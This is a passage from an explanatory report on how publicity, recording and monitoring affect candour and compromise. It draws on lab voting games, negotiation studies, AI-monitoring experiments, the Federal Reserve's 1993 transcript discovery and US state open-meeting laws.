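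When the bonus was large, groups were right 78% of the time under public voting and 66% under secret voting. Among members who knew the answer but favoured the other colour, 79% voted correctly in public and 41% in secret. When the bonus was small, the two systems did about equally well over the whole session, but in the last five rounds the secret groups were right 89% of the time and the public groups 77%. Half of the members who knew nothing abstained under secret voting, leaving the decision to those who knew, but only 22% abstained under public voting. The reward for a correct vote discouraged members from admitting ignorance, which is a useful kind of candour.

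The researchers replaced the audience with a fixed payment because volunteers in earlier experiments had trouble judging one another's competence. The results therefore show how people respond to a reward for being individually right, which resembles publicity only if the public eventually finds out who was right. The temptation to vote dishonestly was also weaker than it would be for a councillor with a brother in the construction business. A point was worth one euro cent, so under secret voting a member with the casting vote gave up only about three cents by voting honestly against the large bonus.

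### Negotiators under the eyes of their constituents

These committee games have a right answer, but negotiators have to find terms that both sides will accept, and the audience that matters to them is usually the people they represent. *Looking Tough* (Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton, 1979) compared negotiators whose constituents were watching with unobserved negotiators, in a task where both sides could gain by trading concessions. The watched negotiators relied more on pressure and argument, and their deals were worth less to the two sides combined.

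Trying to look tough can leave both sides of a negotiation worse off. Suppose a city and a union are negotiating over pay and shift times. The union values winning on pay at 60 and winning on shifts at 40, while the city values pay at 40 and shifts at 60. If they split both issues down the middle, each side gets 50. If the union wins on pay and the city wins on shifts, each gets 60. To find the better deal, the union's negotiator has to reveal that shifts matter less to the union, which its members may see as surrender. A negotiator who insists on winning both issues looks loyal but ends up with 50 or no deal.

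Negotiation textbooks have turned such findings into advice. A chapter summary from McGraw Hill recommends preventing the audience from watching to make concessions by both sides more likely. It advises negotiators who want to limit their own concessions to let their constituents watch, because this makes their position look hard to change. A party that demands open talks may therefore be trying to avoid concessions, even if it cites accountability.

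Experiments have found that time pressure, the size of the conflict and the other side's strategy affect bargaining, as well as visibility. The "constituents" in a laboratory usually have no history with their negotiator and no power after the session ends. Real constituents can vote a legislator out or replace a union leader, so real negotiators are probably more tempted to look tough. But experienced negotiators may know how to hint at a concession without appearing to make one.

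### When an audience improves thinking

An audience can also make people think harder. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability, which they defined as the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to others. Accountability sometimes reduced bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made bias worse.

They concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people reach a judgement than in what they decide. People who know what the audience thinks tend to shift towards its view. People who have already committed themselves to a position tend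 to look for arguments to defend it.

Most political audiences fail several of these tests. A councillor usually knows what the neighbours and the party want, has often made promises during the campaign, and faces viewers who care mainly about the result. An auditor, an appeals court or a panel of outside scientists comes much closer to passing them. This supports Nguyen's preference for more monitoring by fellow experts and fits Madison's worry about delegates who commit themselves in public.

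Prat's advice to judge experts by results suits an audience that cannot follow their reasoning, but experts have a motive to reason well when the audience can follow it. AI tools that help ordinary viewers understand technical arguments could make public audiences more like the kind Lerner and Tetlock recommend. A tool that only tells viewers whether an official agreed with them would push officials towards conformity.

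Much of this research used students, who have little reason to care what an experimenter thinks of them. *Do the Right Thing* instead studied account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies, who brought their professional loyalties to a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise whatever was socially acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The same could easily happen in a government department, where lawyers, economists and press officers sit in one meeting and answer to different superiors.

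### Legislators in Vietnam

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) reports an experiment on 463 members of Vietnam's National Assembly. VietnamNet, the country's best-known online newspaper, gave each of 144 randomly chosen members a web page with transcripts of their speeches and questions and a scorecard of their activity, and updated it during one legislative session. The other 319 got no page.

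Vietnam is a one-party state, but delegates to its assembly comment on draft laws, which is fairly safe, and question ministers in two-day sessions twice a year, which is riskier. A transport minister once resigned after failing to defend his part in a corruption scandal. About 70% of delegates do not speak in the question sessions. The researchers expected exposure to encourage harmless activity and discourage criticism, because leaders who tolerate complaints in a contained setting may not want the whole country to hear them.

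On average, the web pages had no detectable effect on delegates' behavior. Effects appeared only where many people could read the pages. In provinces where about 8% of people had an internet subscription, the level in the country's two biggest cities, delegates with a page asked significantly fewer questions than delegates without one, and their direct criticism of ministers was more than 12% lower. In the 2011 election, delegates with a page were 10% less likely to win another term. The researchers found no sign that voters were responsible. Party officials had declined to renominate some of these delegates and had placed others in districts that were harder to win.

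Assembly debates were already public, but the experiment made delegates' words easier to find by collecting each delegate's contributions in one place on web pages. AI search does much the same for council recordings. The effect grew with internet access, which fits the idea that delegates had been more candid because their words were hard to find. The evidence for that link is weaker than a random comparison would provide, because the researchers assigned the web pages at random but could not assign internet access, and Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City differ from rural provinces in many other ways. Malesky and colleagues call these later findings more speculative. Anderson's World Bank comment on the study, in *Sunshine works*, aptly describes the treatment as an "additional spotlight", since the study did not compare openness with secrecy.

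Elected politicians in a democracy face a different audience. In Uganda, which holds competitive elections, Humphreys and Weinstein published scorecards for randomly chosen members of parliament. Malesky and colleagues report that a pilot analysis found members with scorecards were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. That looks like the discipline effect, although members who attend and speak more often are not necessarily more candid or readier to compromise. Together, the two experiments suggest that the effect of exposure depends a good deal on who can punish the speaker and for what.

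The Vietnam findings may apply more closely to a democracy's civil servants than to its politicians. Voters cannot remove a policy adviser, but a minister embarrassed by the adviser's published doubts can block the adviser's next promotion. Job protection in most democracies makes punishing an adviser this way harder than dropping a delegate from a party list, so the effect should be smaller, but it could have the same cause, fear of punishment by superiors.

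### Factory workers behind a curtain

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a factory in southern China that could make about one in 25 of the mobile phones sold worldwide. Managers had designed it so that they could see every worker from across the floor. Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary recruits. They found that workers had invented faster ways of doing their jobs but stopped using them whenever a manager came near. Staff wore coloured hats to help workers find experts, and the workers also used the colours to see who was coming.

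The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they had no financial reason to work faster. They hid their improvements because explaining them was too much trouble. A training coordinator who had spent nine years at the factory said that workers lacked the data managers wanted and so "can't make a case for our findings". Nguyen has a similar worry about experts whose good reasons outsiders cannot follow, but here the outsiders were the workers' own managers.

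Bernstein went back intending to make the lines more visible. When his team put up a curtain between two lines, a worker said everyone could be much more productive if curtains went all the way round, so Bernstein tested that idea. The factory had about 16 lines, each with a day team and a night team, or 32 teams in all. He chose two lines at random, and their four teams worked inside curtains for five months.

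The curtained teams' output rose from 216.0 to 240.0 defect-free units an hour, while that of the other 28 teams fell from 219.1 to 218.2. The difference-in-differences estimate is 24.0 − (−0.9) = 24.9 units, or about 11%. Estimates that allow for fixed differences between lines range from 14.5 to 16.7 units, or about 7%. The most cautious estimate uses one average per team before the curtains and one after, to avoid treating hundreds of hourly readings as independent evidence. It is 21.2 units, with a standard error of 9.6. Chance is unlikely to explain the gain, but its size is quite uncertain because only two lines had curtains.

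The increase is hard to attribute to the extra effort people sometimes make when researchers pay attention to them. The night workers believed the curtains were there for the day shift, and their output rose even more, from 212 to 247 units.

The curtains hid how the teams worked, but managers could still see each team's hourly output and how many units were faulty. The equivalent in government would be transparency about results but not deliberation. The arrangement worked because it was easy to tell whether a data card functioned. An office that processes benefit claims could copy it fairly directly. A team that drafts housing policy has no hourly output to count, so a curtain around it would hide good improvisation and bad faith equally well. The workers' secrets were also useful, unlike the one that officials kept in Ferguson.

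### AI as the watcher

None of these experiments used AI to do the watching. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, compared AI with human monitoring in four studies. In the first, 107 American adults recalled one occasion when a person had monitored and evaluated them and another when AI had. They rated their autonomy lower under AI (2.8 on a seven-point scale) than under a person (3.3), and reported a stronger wish to avoid, criticise or game the AI monitoring. The situations they remembered may have been very different in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that AI itself caused these differences.

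The next two studies were laboratory experiments on Zoom, with 157 and 117 participants, most of them students. Groups first thought up themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored them. The feed was an ordinary Zoom account set up by the researchers. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Participants then worked alone for five minutes on attractions for the park.

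In the first experiment, participants who thought an AI was monitoring them came up with an average of 6.1 attractions, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by a human assistant. About 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring afterwards, compared with 7% of the human group. But the assistant had dropped in to speak to participants, whereas the AI feed had stayed on screen and sent text. In the second experiment, where the two conditions were made alike, the gap narrowed to 6.2 ideas against 7.7.

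The drop in ideas is the evidence closest to the chilling effect that worries officials, because early policy discussion also depends on people offering ideas that may turn out to be bad. Its cause is uncertain. Schlund and Zitek expected people to hold back because they felt less free, but in the second experiment the loss of autonomy did not account for the lower output. Unease or distraction may explain it instead. The experiments also had no unwatched group, so they cannot show whether AI monitoring lowered output or human monitoring raised it. The researchers counted ideas but did not measure how bold or unpopular they were.

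In the fourth study, 814 adults imagined working in a call centre where either a person or an algorithm analysed a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they expected to feel less free under the algorithm (2.5 on the scale) than under a person (2.9). When the purpose was to give them feedback to help them improve, the difference disappeared.

Earlier work suggests why the purpose matters. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) proposed that people find tracking less unpleasant when they believe that no human is involved. According to Schlund and Zitek's summary of that work, people felt freer when an algorithm both tracked them and gave the feedback than when a human gave it, mainly where the aim was self-improvement. People lose the fear of being judged when a machine reports only to them, but a machine that evaluates them adds the fear that it will misread them, because they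 expect it to miss the context.

Officials are likely to worry both that journalists, opponents and employers will read an AI's record of a council meeting and that the AI will lose context, since a sarcastic remark may look sincere in its summary. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025), a study of online gig workers, argues that loss of context is a neglected reason why workers comply with algorithmic monitoring, alter it or resist it. The study surveyed 435 European workers in three rounds, so it can show which attitudes go together but not what AI monitoring causes.

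None of these participants was an official, and none spoke in a meeting that an AI notetaker was recording for others to read. Schlund and Zitek also ran their studies before the release of ChatGPT, when people had much less experience of what AI could do with their words. Familiarity with AI might make officials relax, or it might make them more aware of how easily their words can be searched. The volunteers on Zoom were monitored for only a few minutes while they came up with ideas for a theme park, and nobody they knew would see those ideas.

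## Recorded deliberation in central banks and courts

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve, have their careers at stake, while the volunteers in the laboratory committees had only a few francs. In 1993 FOMC members learned that outsiders might one day read almost everything they had said in private. The Fed has records from before and after then, so researchers can compare how the same people talked when they expected privacy and when they did not.

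### The archive that members did not know about

The Federal Open Market Committee has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time. From the mid-1970s staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were erased afterward. Staff did record over the tapes, but they first typed nearly verbatim transcripts and kept a copy of each.

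*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how the Fed's archive of meeting transcripts came to light. Congressman Henry Gonzalez, angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to the markets, was pressing it to open up. Most members learned of the archive in a conference call on October 15, 1993, while the Fed was preparing for a hearing. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, was at first evasive with Congress and argued against releasing anything verbatim. He had warned that if members had to worry about their half-formed ideas becoming public, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". According to Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate*, the discovery drew comparisons with President Nixon's secret recordings.

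The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. It formally extended the rule to new meetings in February 1995, but members could expect this from November 1993. Because the Fed releases a whole calendar year of transcripts at a time, the delay is often longer than five years and can reach six, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*.

This is a good natural experiment because the push came from politicians, not from worry about how the committee was deliberating. It also surprised most members, so few could have adjusted beforehand.

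### Turning talk into data

Hansen and colleagues wanted to measure both the discipline effect and the conformity effect, which Prat had studied in theory. They collected the transcripts of all 149 regular meetings that Greenspan chaired between 1987 and 2006, about 5.5 million words, and focused on two parts of each meeting.

In the economic round, members describe the state of the economy, usually after weeks of preparation. Greenspan said little in this round. In the policy round, he opened by saying what he thought the committee should do, and the others responded. Hansen and colleagues expected to see discipline mostly in the economic round, where preparation matters, and conformity in the policy round, where members react to a powerful colleague's position.

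The researchers used a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation to find out what members were talking about. The model treats a topic as a list of words, each with a probability, and a statement as a mixture of topics. Suppose "price" makes up 10% of the words in a topic about inflation and 1% of the words in a topic about jobs. In a statement that is three-quarters about inflation and one-quarter about jobs, the expected share of "price" is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 1% = 7.75% of the words. The algorithm uses the words in thousands of statements to estimate the topics and mixtures that best explain them, without any preset list of which words belong together.

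The researchers set the number of topics at 40. Many were easy to recognise, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices. To find out which topics revealed a member's views on policy, they used the work of the economist Ellen Meade, who had read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted each time a member spoke in favour of a higher or lower interest rate than Greenspan proposed. Formal votes were nearly always unanimous or close to it, so spoken disagreement was much more informative. A statistical procedure selected the topics that best predicted this disagreement, 12 for the economic round and 10 for the policy round. It also estimated each member's probability of agreeing with Greenspan at each meeting, based on the topics they discussed.

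For the other, simpler measures, the researchers counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also measured how much time each member spent on topics about data, how much members concentrated on a few policy topics, and how closely each member's mix of topics matched the committee's average.

### Newcomers and veterans

The first comparison covered the 19 members who were serving at the time of the discovery, over the four years before and the four years after November 1993. In the policy round, they spoke about 30% more words after the discovery but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They cited 45% more numbers in that round and 53% more in the economic round. The meetings had become more scripted, with less back and forth.

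Much else changed in those eight years, including a recession and recovery. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. So the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare newer members with more experienced ones. All the members were exposed to the new rule, but if Holmström is right, a newcomer to the Fed should react more strongly than someone who has worked there for 20 years.

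Their equation predicts each measure for each member at each meeting as

member's usual level + meeting's usual level + η × experience + φ × experience × (1 after the discovery, 0 before).

Experience means years worked in the Federal Reserve system. The meeting term removes anything that affected everyone equally, such as a recession, and the member term removes lasting differences between people. The coefficient φ is the change in the effect of each extra year of experience after the discovery. For numbers cited in the economic round, φ was −0.21. A newcomer's count therefore rose by 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 numbers per meeting relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. The average before the discovery was 8.3.

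The table gives the change for newcomers relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the earlier average.

| Measure | Economic round | Policy round |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data topics | +24% | no clear change |
| Statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Focus on a few policy topics | no clear change | +9% |
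| Similarity to the committee's average topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Predicted probability of agreeing with Greenspan | not measured | +3.5% |

The two rounds differed largely as the researchers expected. In the economic round, newcomers brought more data and raised topics that others had not. In the policy round, they joined in less, kept to a narrower agenda and sounded more like their colleagues.

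The evidence for conformity is stronger on participation than on dissent. The fall in questions and statements is much larger than the 3.5% rise in predicted agreement, which is no longer statistically significant when the analysis uses 70 topics instead of 40. When Meade's record of who disagreed aloud replaces the prediction, newcomers again seem to dissent less, but the difference could be due to chance.

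The evidence for discipline also has a weak point. Hansen and colleagues ran a placebo test, pretending that the discovery had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant changed, so a real effect should vanish. Most of the placebo estimates were small or pointed in a different direction, but newcomers' use of numbers in the economic round rose by 47.5%, almost exactly as much as in the real experiment. They treated this as noise because the placebo sample was smaller and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. They may be right, but the placebo result makes the 48% in the table less convincing. The results for data topics and for numbers in the policy round are more convincing, since both moved the other way in the placebo test.

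Newcomers may have cited more numbers because they felt the pressure Nguyen describes to give reasons that outsiders can check, rather than because they knew more. To tell the difference, the researchers needed some sign that newcomers' remarks had become more useful to their colleagues.

### Whether newcomers became more influential

Their test uses an idea from PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Similarly, a committee member counts as influential if influential colleagues later talk about the same things.

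Suppose a committee has two members, A and B. B's later remarks resemble A's earlier remarks three times as closely as B's own earlier remarks, while A's later remarks resemble both members' earlier remarks equally. A's influence score is then half of itself plus three-quarters of B's score. If the two scores add up to 1, A's is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.6.

Hansen and colleagues measured influence within a meeting, from the economic round to the policy round, and between meetings, from one policy round to the next. After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans in both cases, by about 1% to 7% depending on the measure of similarity. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%. Influence on Greenspan matters because the committee worked rather like a group of his advisers and rarely if ever adopted a policy he did not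 favour.

The argument that discipline outweighed conformity depends on this result. Extra preparation should make members' statements more informative, while conformity should make them less so. By this reasoning, if colleagues took up newcomers' topics more often, the gain from preparation must have been larger than the loss from conformity.

The measure does not distinguish persuasion from anticipation. A newcomer who guesses what Greenspan will want to discuss at the next meeting, and discusses it first, will look influential, and conformists have good reason to make such guesses. The gains within meetings are harder to explain this way, because they start from the economic round, where newcomers had become less like their colleagues. But those gains are small, and some are no longer statistically significant when the researchers study a shorter period.

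Even if newcomers did become more influential, the committee may not have made better decisions, as Hansen and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is about what members knew and discussed, and a better-informed committee can still set the wrong interest rate.

### Did members stop disagreeing?

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had already used the same event to test a model of career concerns. They asked whether members voiced disagreement less often once they expected publication. In the 2004 working paper, they reported that members did, both on the interest rate and on the "bias", the committee's stated leaning about its next move.

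Dissent is a closer measure of candour than the number of questions or the breadth of topics, so this finding deserves weight, but the study had no comparison group. Members might have disagreed less after 1993 because the economy was calmer or because Greenspan had become more dominant. When Hansen and colleagues made their own before-and-after comparison, controlling for recessions and economic uncertainty, predicted agreement with Greenspan did not rise. Their measure is indirect, though, whereas Meade read what people said.

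The method used by Hansen and colleagues has the opposite limitation, because it detects only differences between newcomers and veterans. If the prospect of publication made all 19 members equally cautious, the meeting term in the equation would absorb the effect and the study would show no effect. The two studies could therefore both be right if dissent fell across the committee and fell somewhat more among newcomers.

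Several rival explanations apply to both studies. President Clinton appointed more academic economists to the committee during the 1990s, which might account for the more technical talk. Hansen and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by following only people who were already members in 1993. Four of those members had learned of the archive earlier that year, but leaving them out made the estimated effects larger. Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, suggested that inexperience matters only in a member's first six months. Dropping each member's first few meetings weakened the results somewhat, but most still held.

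The argument may instead have moved into private talks before the meetings, as Greenspan had predicted, which would also reduce open disagreement. Laurence Meyer, a governor in the late 1990s, wrote that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The regional presidents, who lived in other cities, had less of this contact. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis without the governors, and the results became stronger. Pre-meetings are thus unlikely to explain the changes, although the analysis does not show whether they became more common.

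The possibility that a different disclosure mattered is harder to dismiss. American Banker's *Talk less, smile more* notes that the committee did not officially announce changes in interest rates until 1994. Before that, traders had to infer them from the Fed's activity in the money markets. So within a few months of the discovery, members also had to start defending their decisions in public as soon as they made them. If newcomers found that more daunting than veterans did, their reaction would appear in the equation as an effect of the transcripts.

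People who were there agree that the style of discussion changed, so light editing of the transcripts cannot be the whole explanation. Donald Kohn, then on the Fed's staff and later its vice chair, told Reuters that publication had impeded discussion "to some extent." He said members relied more on prepared statements afterwards and also prepared more.

Fed officials also conformed before anyone expected their deliberations to be published. Hansen and colleagues quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, who said that a young president with a career to build and a family to feed tended to oppose the governors more gently. His remark appeared in a 1987 book, before that expectation arose, so such a president was worried about people inside the Fed, as Schlesinger was about people inside the White House.

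### The Bank of England's split meeting

If publication improves prepared remarks but damages spontaneous ones, a committee could publish only the prepared ones. The Bank of England adopted such a rule on Warsh's advice.

In 2014 the Bank of England asked Warsh to review how its Monetary Policy Committee, the British counterpart of the FOMC, kept and published its records. The committee recorded its two-day meetings to help staff write minutes, but did not publish transcripts. *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, an interview with Meade by the journalist Kathleen Hays, reports that Warsh wanted the recorder off on the first day, when members discuss the state of the economy, so that they could offer half-formed judgements without fear of looking foolish. Good minutes would still summarise that discussion. He wanted the Bank to record all of the second day, when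 members argue for a decision, and publish the transcript after a long delay. The Bank accepted his advice, and in August 2015 it committed to publishing second-day transcripts after eight years.

Hansen and colleagues approve of this arrangement. By then, members usually debated freely on the first day and read out prepared explanations on the second. Publishing a prepared explanation does little harm, since its author has already finished thinking, and the prospect of publication should encourage a better argument.

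Nobody can test the Bank's arrangement as researchers tested the Fed's. They could compare FOMC meetings before and after 1993 only because staff had kept transcripts of discussions that members thought were private. The Bank has no such record of the first days of its meetings, and the minutes are unlikely to show whether members became bolder or lazier once the recorder was off.

### Warsh's proposal for the Federal Reserve

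Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, proposed in a 2023 interview that it record and publish only a final "decision round", in which members explain their votes. He said that policymakers "do not want to appear wrong with the benefit of hindsight" and so hedge when they know they are being recorded. Reuters reported the interview, which was for a forthcoming book, in May 2026.

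In Prat's model, experts are honest because they expect to be judged in hindsight, but they cannot hedge. A real policymaker can say that inflation will probably fall but might not, and no later reader can prove that wrong. Delaying publication by five years does not discourage such remarks and may encourage them.

Warsh also said that if members thought a decision was 60–40 one way, he would like them to argue as if it were 95–5. That would make meetings livelier but less candid, because a member who is 60% sure and speaks as though 95% sure is hiding a doubt that colleagues might want to hear. Warsh is arguing for vigorous debate, which may bring out more considerations even if speakers exaggerate.

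A further difficulty is that the two central banks arrange their meetings differently. Under Greenspan, FOMC members prepared their remarks for the economic round and improvised more in the policy round. Hansen and colleagues found the benefits of publication largely in the economic round and the harms in the policy round. If the Fed recorded only the policy round, it would therefore stop publishing the discussion that publication seemed to improve and keep publishing the one it seemed to harm. If the British rule works, it is because members write out their second-day remarks in advance. The Fed would have to reorganise its meetings to have a free debate first and prepared explanations afterwards.

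Kohn agreed with part of Warsh's diagnosis, but he told Reuters that recent chairs had also reduced spontaneity by discussing members' views with them before each meeting. Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, was known for consulting his colleagues at length. If these consultations are a large part of the problem, a chair can cut them back without changing the policy on transcripts. Kohn also said that the recordings help staff write the minutes and are valuable to historians.

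Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed's relations with Congress, was more concerned about appearances. She told Reuters that suspicion would grow as soon as people heard the tape recorder was off, and that changes to disclosure are hard to reverse. Her warning is especially relevant in 2026, when President Trump is seeking more influence over the Fed. A transcript can show whether members discussed political pressure, which a prepared explanation of a vote almost certainly would not mention.

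Meade, whose research found less dissent after 1993, was not sure that the Fed needed the change. She told Hays that meetings were wide-ranging when she left in 2021 and that members could still debate through prepared statements. She also noted that each member of the British committee answers individually to Parliament, so publishing each member's explanation has an obvious use there, whereas the FOMC answers to Congress as a body. Meade expected that Warsh would have to consult Congress and get the committee's agreement, at least by a show of hands.

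### What had changed by December 2026

At his first press conference as chair, on June 17, 2026, Warsh announced five task forces, including one on communications, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026). He expected the communications review to cover transcripts, minutes, press conferences and forecasts, and said he did not want to prejudge the result. He hoped most of the task forces would finish by the end of the year. The Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) names the leaders of the communications task force as Peter Fisher, a business school professor, Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England.

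Some people want the review to lead to more transparency. *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, October 2026) reported that the former official, Robert Hetzel, wanted the Fed to publish its transcripts sooner, along with the Tealbook, the staff's briefing on the economy and the policy options. Hetzel argued that this would make the Fed more accountable. Meade would not shorten the five-year delay on transcripts, arguing that members need to feel that nobody will read their words right away.

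*The Curious Case of the Vanished FOMC Blackout Schedule* (Cloud Y, 2026) describes the Fed's November announcement that one of its 2027 meetings would cover broad questions of strategy, with no vote on interest rates. That lets members debate without having to defend a decision the same day. But the Fed does not appear to have announced any change to its transcripts by early December 2026, so the rule of publishing everything after five years still seems to apply.

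At the June press conference, Warsh said that discussion of the only proposal had been "quite limited", and also that members had had "a good family fight" over two days. Both may be true, since members could have argued about inflation generally and agreed quickly on what to do about it. Anyone will be able to check this against the transcript, which is due for release in early 2032 under the current rule.

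### Officials without a five-year delay

The FOMC differs from most public bodies in ways that probably make publishing its transcripts less harmful. The transcripts come out at least five years after each meeting. Its members are experts with secure positions, and governors can serve terms of up to 14 years. Members who want to look better prepared can get help from large research staffs. A part-time councillor who feels the same pressure may have nobody to ask for better figures and may say less instead.

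The committee's newcomers are a better guide to elected officials than its veterans are. The newcomers reacted more strongly because they still had reputations to make, and a politician who faces voters every few years is always in a similar position. If newcomers to the FOMC asked many fewer questions because their words would be published five years later, a councillor whose words are searchable the same evening could well react more. How much more is a guess, since nobody repeated the Fed's experiment with a shorter delay.

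The study is also an early example of what AI monitoring of officials can do. Using a method from 2003, Hansen and colleagues estimated how likely each member was to disagree with the chair, even at meetings where the member had not openly disagreed. They did this for research, years after the meetings. A current AI model could produce similar estimates for any body that publishes recordings, as soon as the meeting ends, and a journalist or a political opponent could use them.

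Most high courts discuss their cases behind closed doors, but the eleven justices of Brazil's Supreme Court debate and vote in open session, and the public channel TV Justiça has broadcast the full court's sessions live since 2002. Because the sessions were already public, the broadcasts enlarged the audience without changing what people were legally allowed to see, much as the web pages did for Vietnam's legislators. Researchers have found that the justices' opinions became longer after the broadcasts began. The economist Felipe Lopes attributes this to justices using free airtime as politicians do, to raise their own profiles.

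Longer opinions could reflect better preparation, posturing or both, and their length alone is not enough to determine which. The court also changed in other ways, with three new justices joining in 2003. The Fed's newcomers spoke less often when they expected publication, whereas the Brazilian justices wrote longer opinions. Justices have secure posts until a compulsory retirement age, so they had little to fear from standing out and possibly something to gain.

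Jurors have no careers to protect in the jury room, so studying them helps separate the effect of being recorded from the effect of having an audience. American law usually keeps their discussions secret. Congress banned the recording of federal juries in 1956, after University of Chicago researchers secretly recorded juries in Kansas. In the late 1990s, however, Arizona's courts let Shari Diamond, Neil Vidmar and their colleagues film 50 civil juries in Tucson. The state had begun allowing civil jurors to discuss the evidence during a trial and wanted to know how this worked. The jurors agreed to the cameras, and the researchers promised to keep the recordings confidential.

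In most of the cases that the researchers checked for talk of insurance, the filmed jurors discussed whether one of the parties was insured, a subject that courts generally want them to leave out of their decision. There were no unfilmed juries for comparison, so the jurors may have been more careful than usual in ways that the recordings cannot reveal. But they spoke freely enough to break the rules on camera, when the only people who would watch were researchers with no power over them.

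## Open legislatures and compromise

Legislators answer to people who can end their careers, including voters, party leaders and donors. They also have to compromise more than most officials, because a bill usually needs votes from members who want different things. If exposure makes compromise harder, a legislature that opens its meetings should pass fewer bills, finish its budgets later or split more sharply along party lines. Researchers can test these predictions because American state legislatures opened their meetings at different times, and some later closed them again.

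### Fifty state legislatures

Harden and Kirkland (2020), in *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?*, traced when each state's open-meeting rules began and whether they covered the legislature. Some rules are much older than the sunshine laws of the 1960s and 1970s; Nevada's is in its constitution of 1864. By Harden and Kirkland's coding, 21 states have given their legislatures exemptions that city councils and school boards did not get. Eight did so from the start, and the other 13 opened their legislatures' meetings first and closed some of them later.

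Ten states exempted a range of bodies, from subcommittees to ethics committees. Six exempted only party bodies, mainly caucuses, where one party's legislators meet to agree on a position. Nineteen of the 21 states exempted caucuses in some form.

The study uses a difference-in-differences design that covers 50 states over several decades. Its main equation resembles the one Hansen and colleagues used for the Federal Reserve, with states in place of committee members and years in place of meetings. It also controls for changes in a state's ideology, population and term limits.

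Harden and Kirkland measured five outcomes: the share of bills enacted, the distance between the parties, how often members vote with their party, how smoothly the budget changes, and whether the budget is late. They measured the fourth with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most spending barely changes from year to year but a few items change enormously. Political scientists often see that pattern as a sign of gridlock that occasionally breaks.

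Legislatures decide whether to be open, and a gridlocked one might be more inclined to close its meetings. One version of the analysis therefore makes the open and closed groups more alike by giving more weight to states whose status was unexpected given their traits. The table shows the results for the four outcomes with published weighted estimates. Harden and Kirkland called an effect meaningful if it was at least half a standard deviation of the outcome.

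| Outcome | Years | Meaningful change | Estimated effect of openness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bills enacted | 1970–2016 | 0.09 | −0.014 | −0.050 to 0.022 |
| Distance between parties | 1993–2016 | 0.25 | 0.076 | −0.105 to 0.257 |
| Voting with the party (points) | 1995–2014 | 7 | −1.8 | −5.8 to 2.2 |
| Budget kurtosis | 1980–2017 | 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.004 to 0.135 |

Open legislatures were also no more likely to pass a late budget. Harden and Kirkland conclude that there is essentially no support for the claim that open meetings obstruct compromise. They got broadly the same result when they used several other methods, allowed up to four years for effects to appear, and analyzed each decade separately.

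The exceptions were in the direction critics of openness would expect. Budget kurtosis was higher in open states in several versions of the analysis, although the effect shrank when the researchers allowed time for it to develop. One method found that members of open legislatures voted with their party 4.2 points more often, with an interval of 2.6 to 5.9. Harden and Kirkland consider these effects too small to matter because they are smaller than half a standard deviation.

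That line favors the conclusion that nothing happened. The data allow a fall of up to about 5 percentage points in the share of proposals enacted, which Harden and Kirkland translate into 107 fewer bills a year in an average legislature with 2,147 proposals. They call this small, but it would be a fifth of the output of a legislature that enacts a quarter of its proposals. A fall that large is unlikely because it is at the edge of the interval, and another method found that open legislatures enacted slightly more bills.

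A more serious weakness is that the data on party conflict start late. Figures on the distance between parties begin in 1993 and figures on party voting in 1995. By then every state had adopted its law except Nebraska, whose legislature has no parties. The only legal changes those two measures cover are therefore closures of meetings: Idaho and Pennsylvania in 1998, Ohio in 2002 and Massachusetts in 2009. Ohio exempted only caucuses, and Pennsylvania exempted caucuses and ethics committees. Kirkland and Harden (2022), in *Compromise*, a chapter of their later book, stress that the study had enough statistical power to find an effect, but four partial closures are still not a good guide to what happened when dozens of states opened up in the 1970s. The results on bills and late budgets are more persuasive because those records cover that decade.

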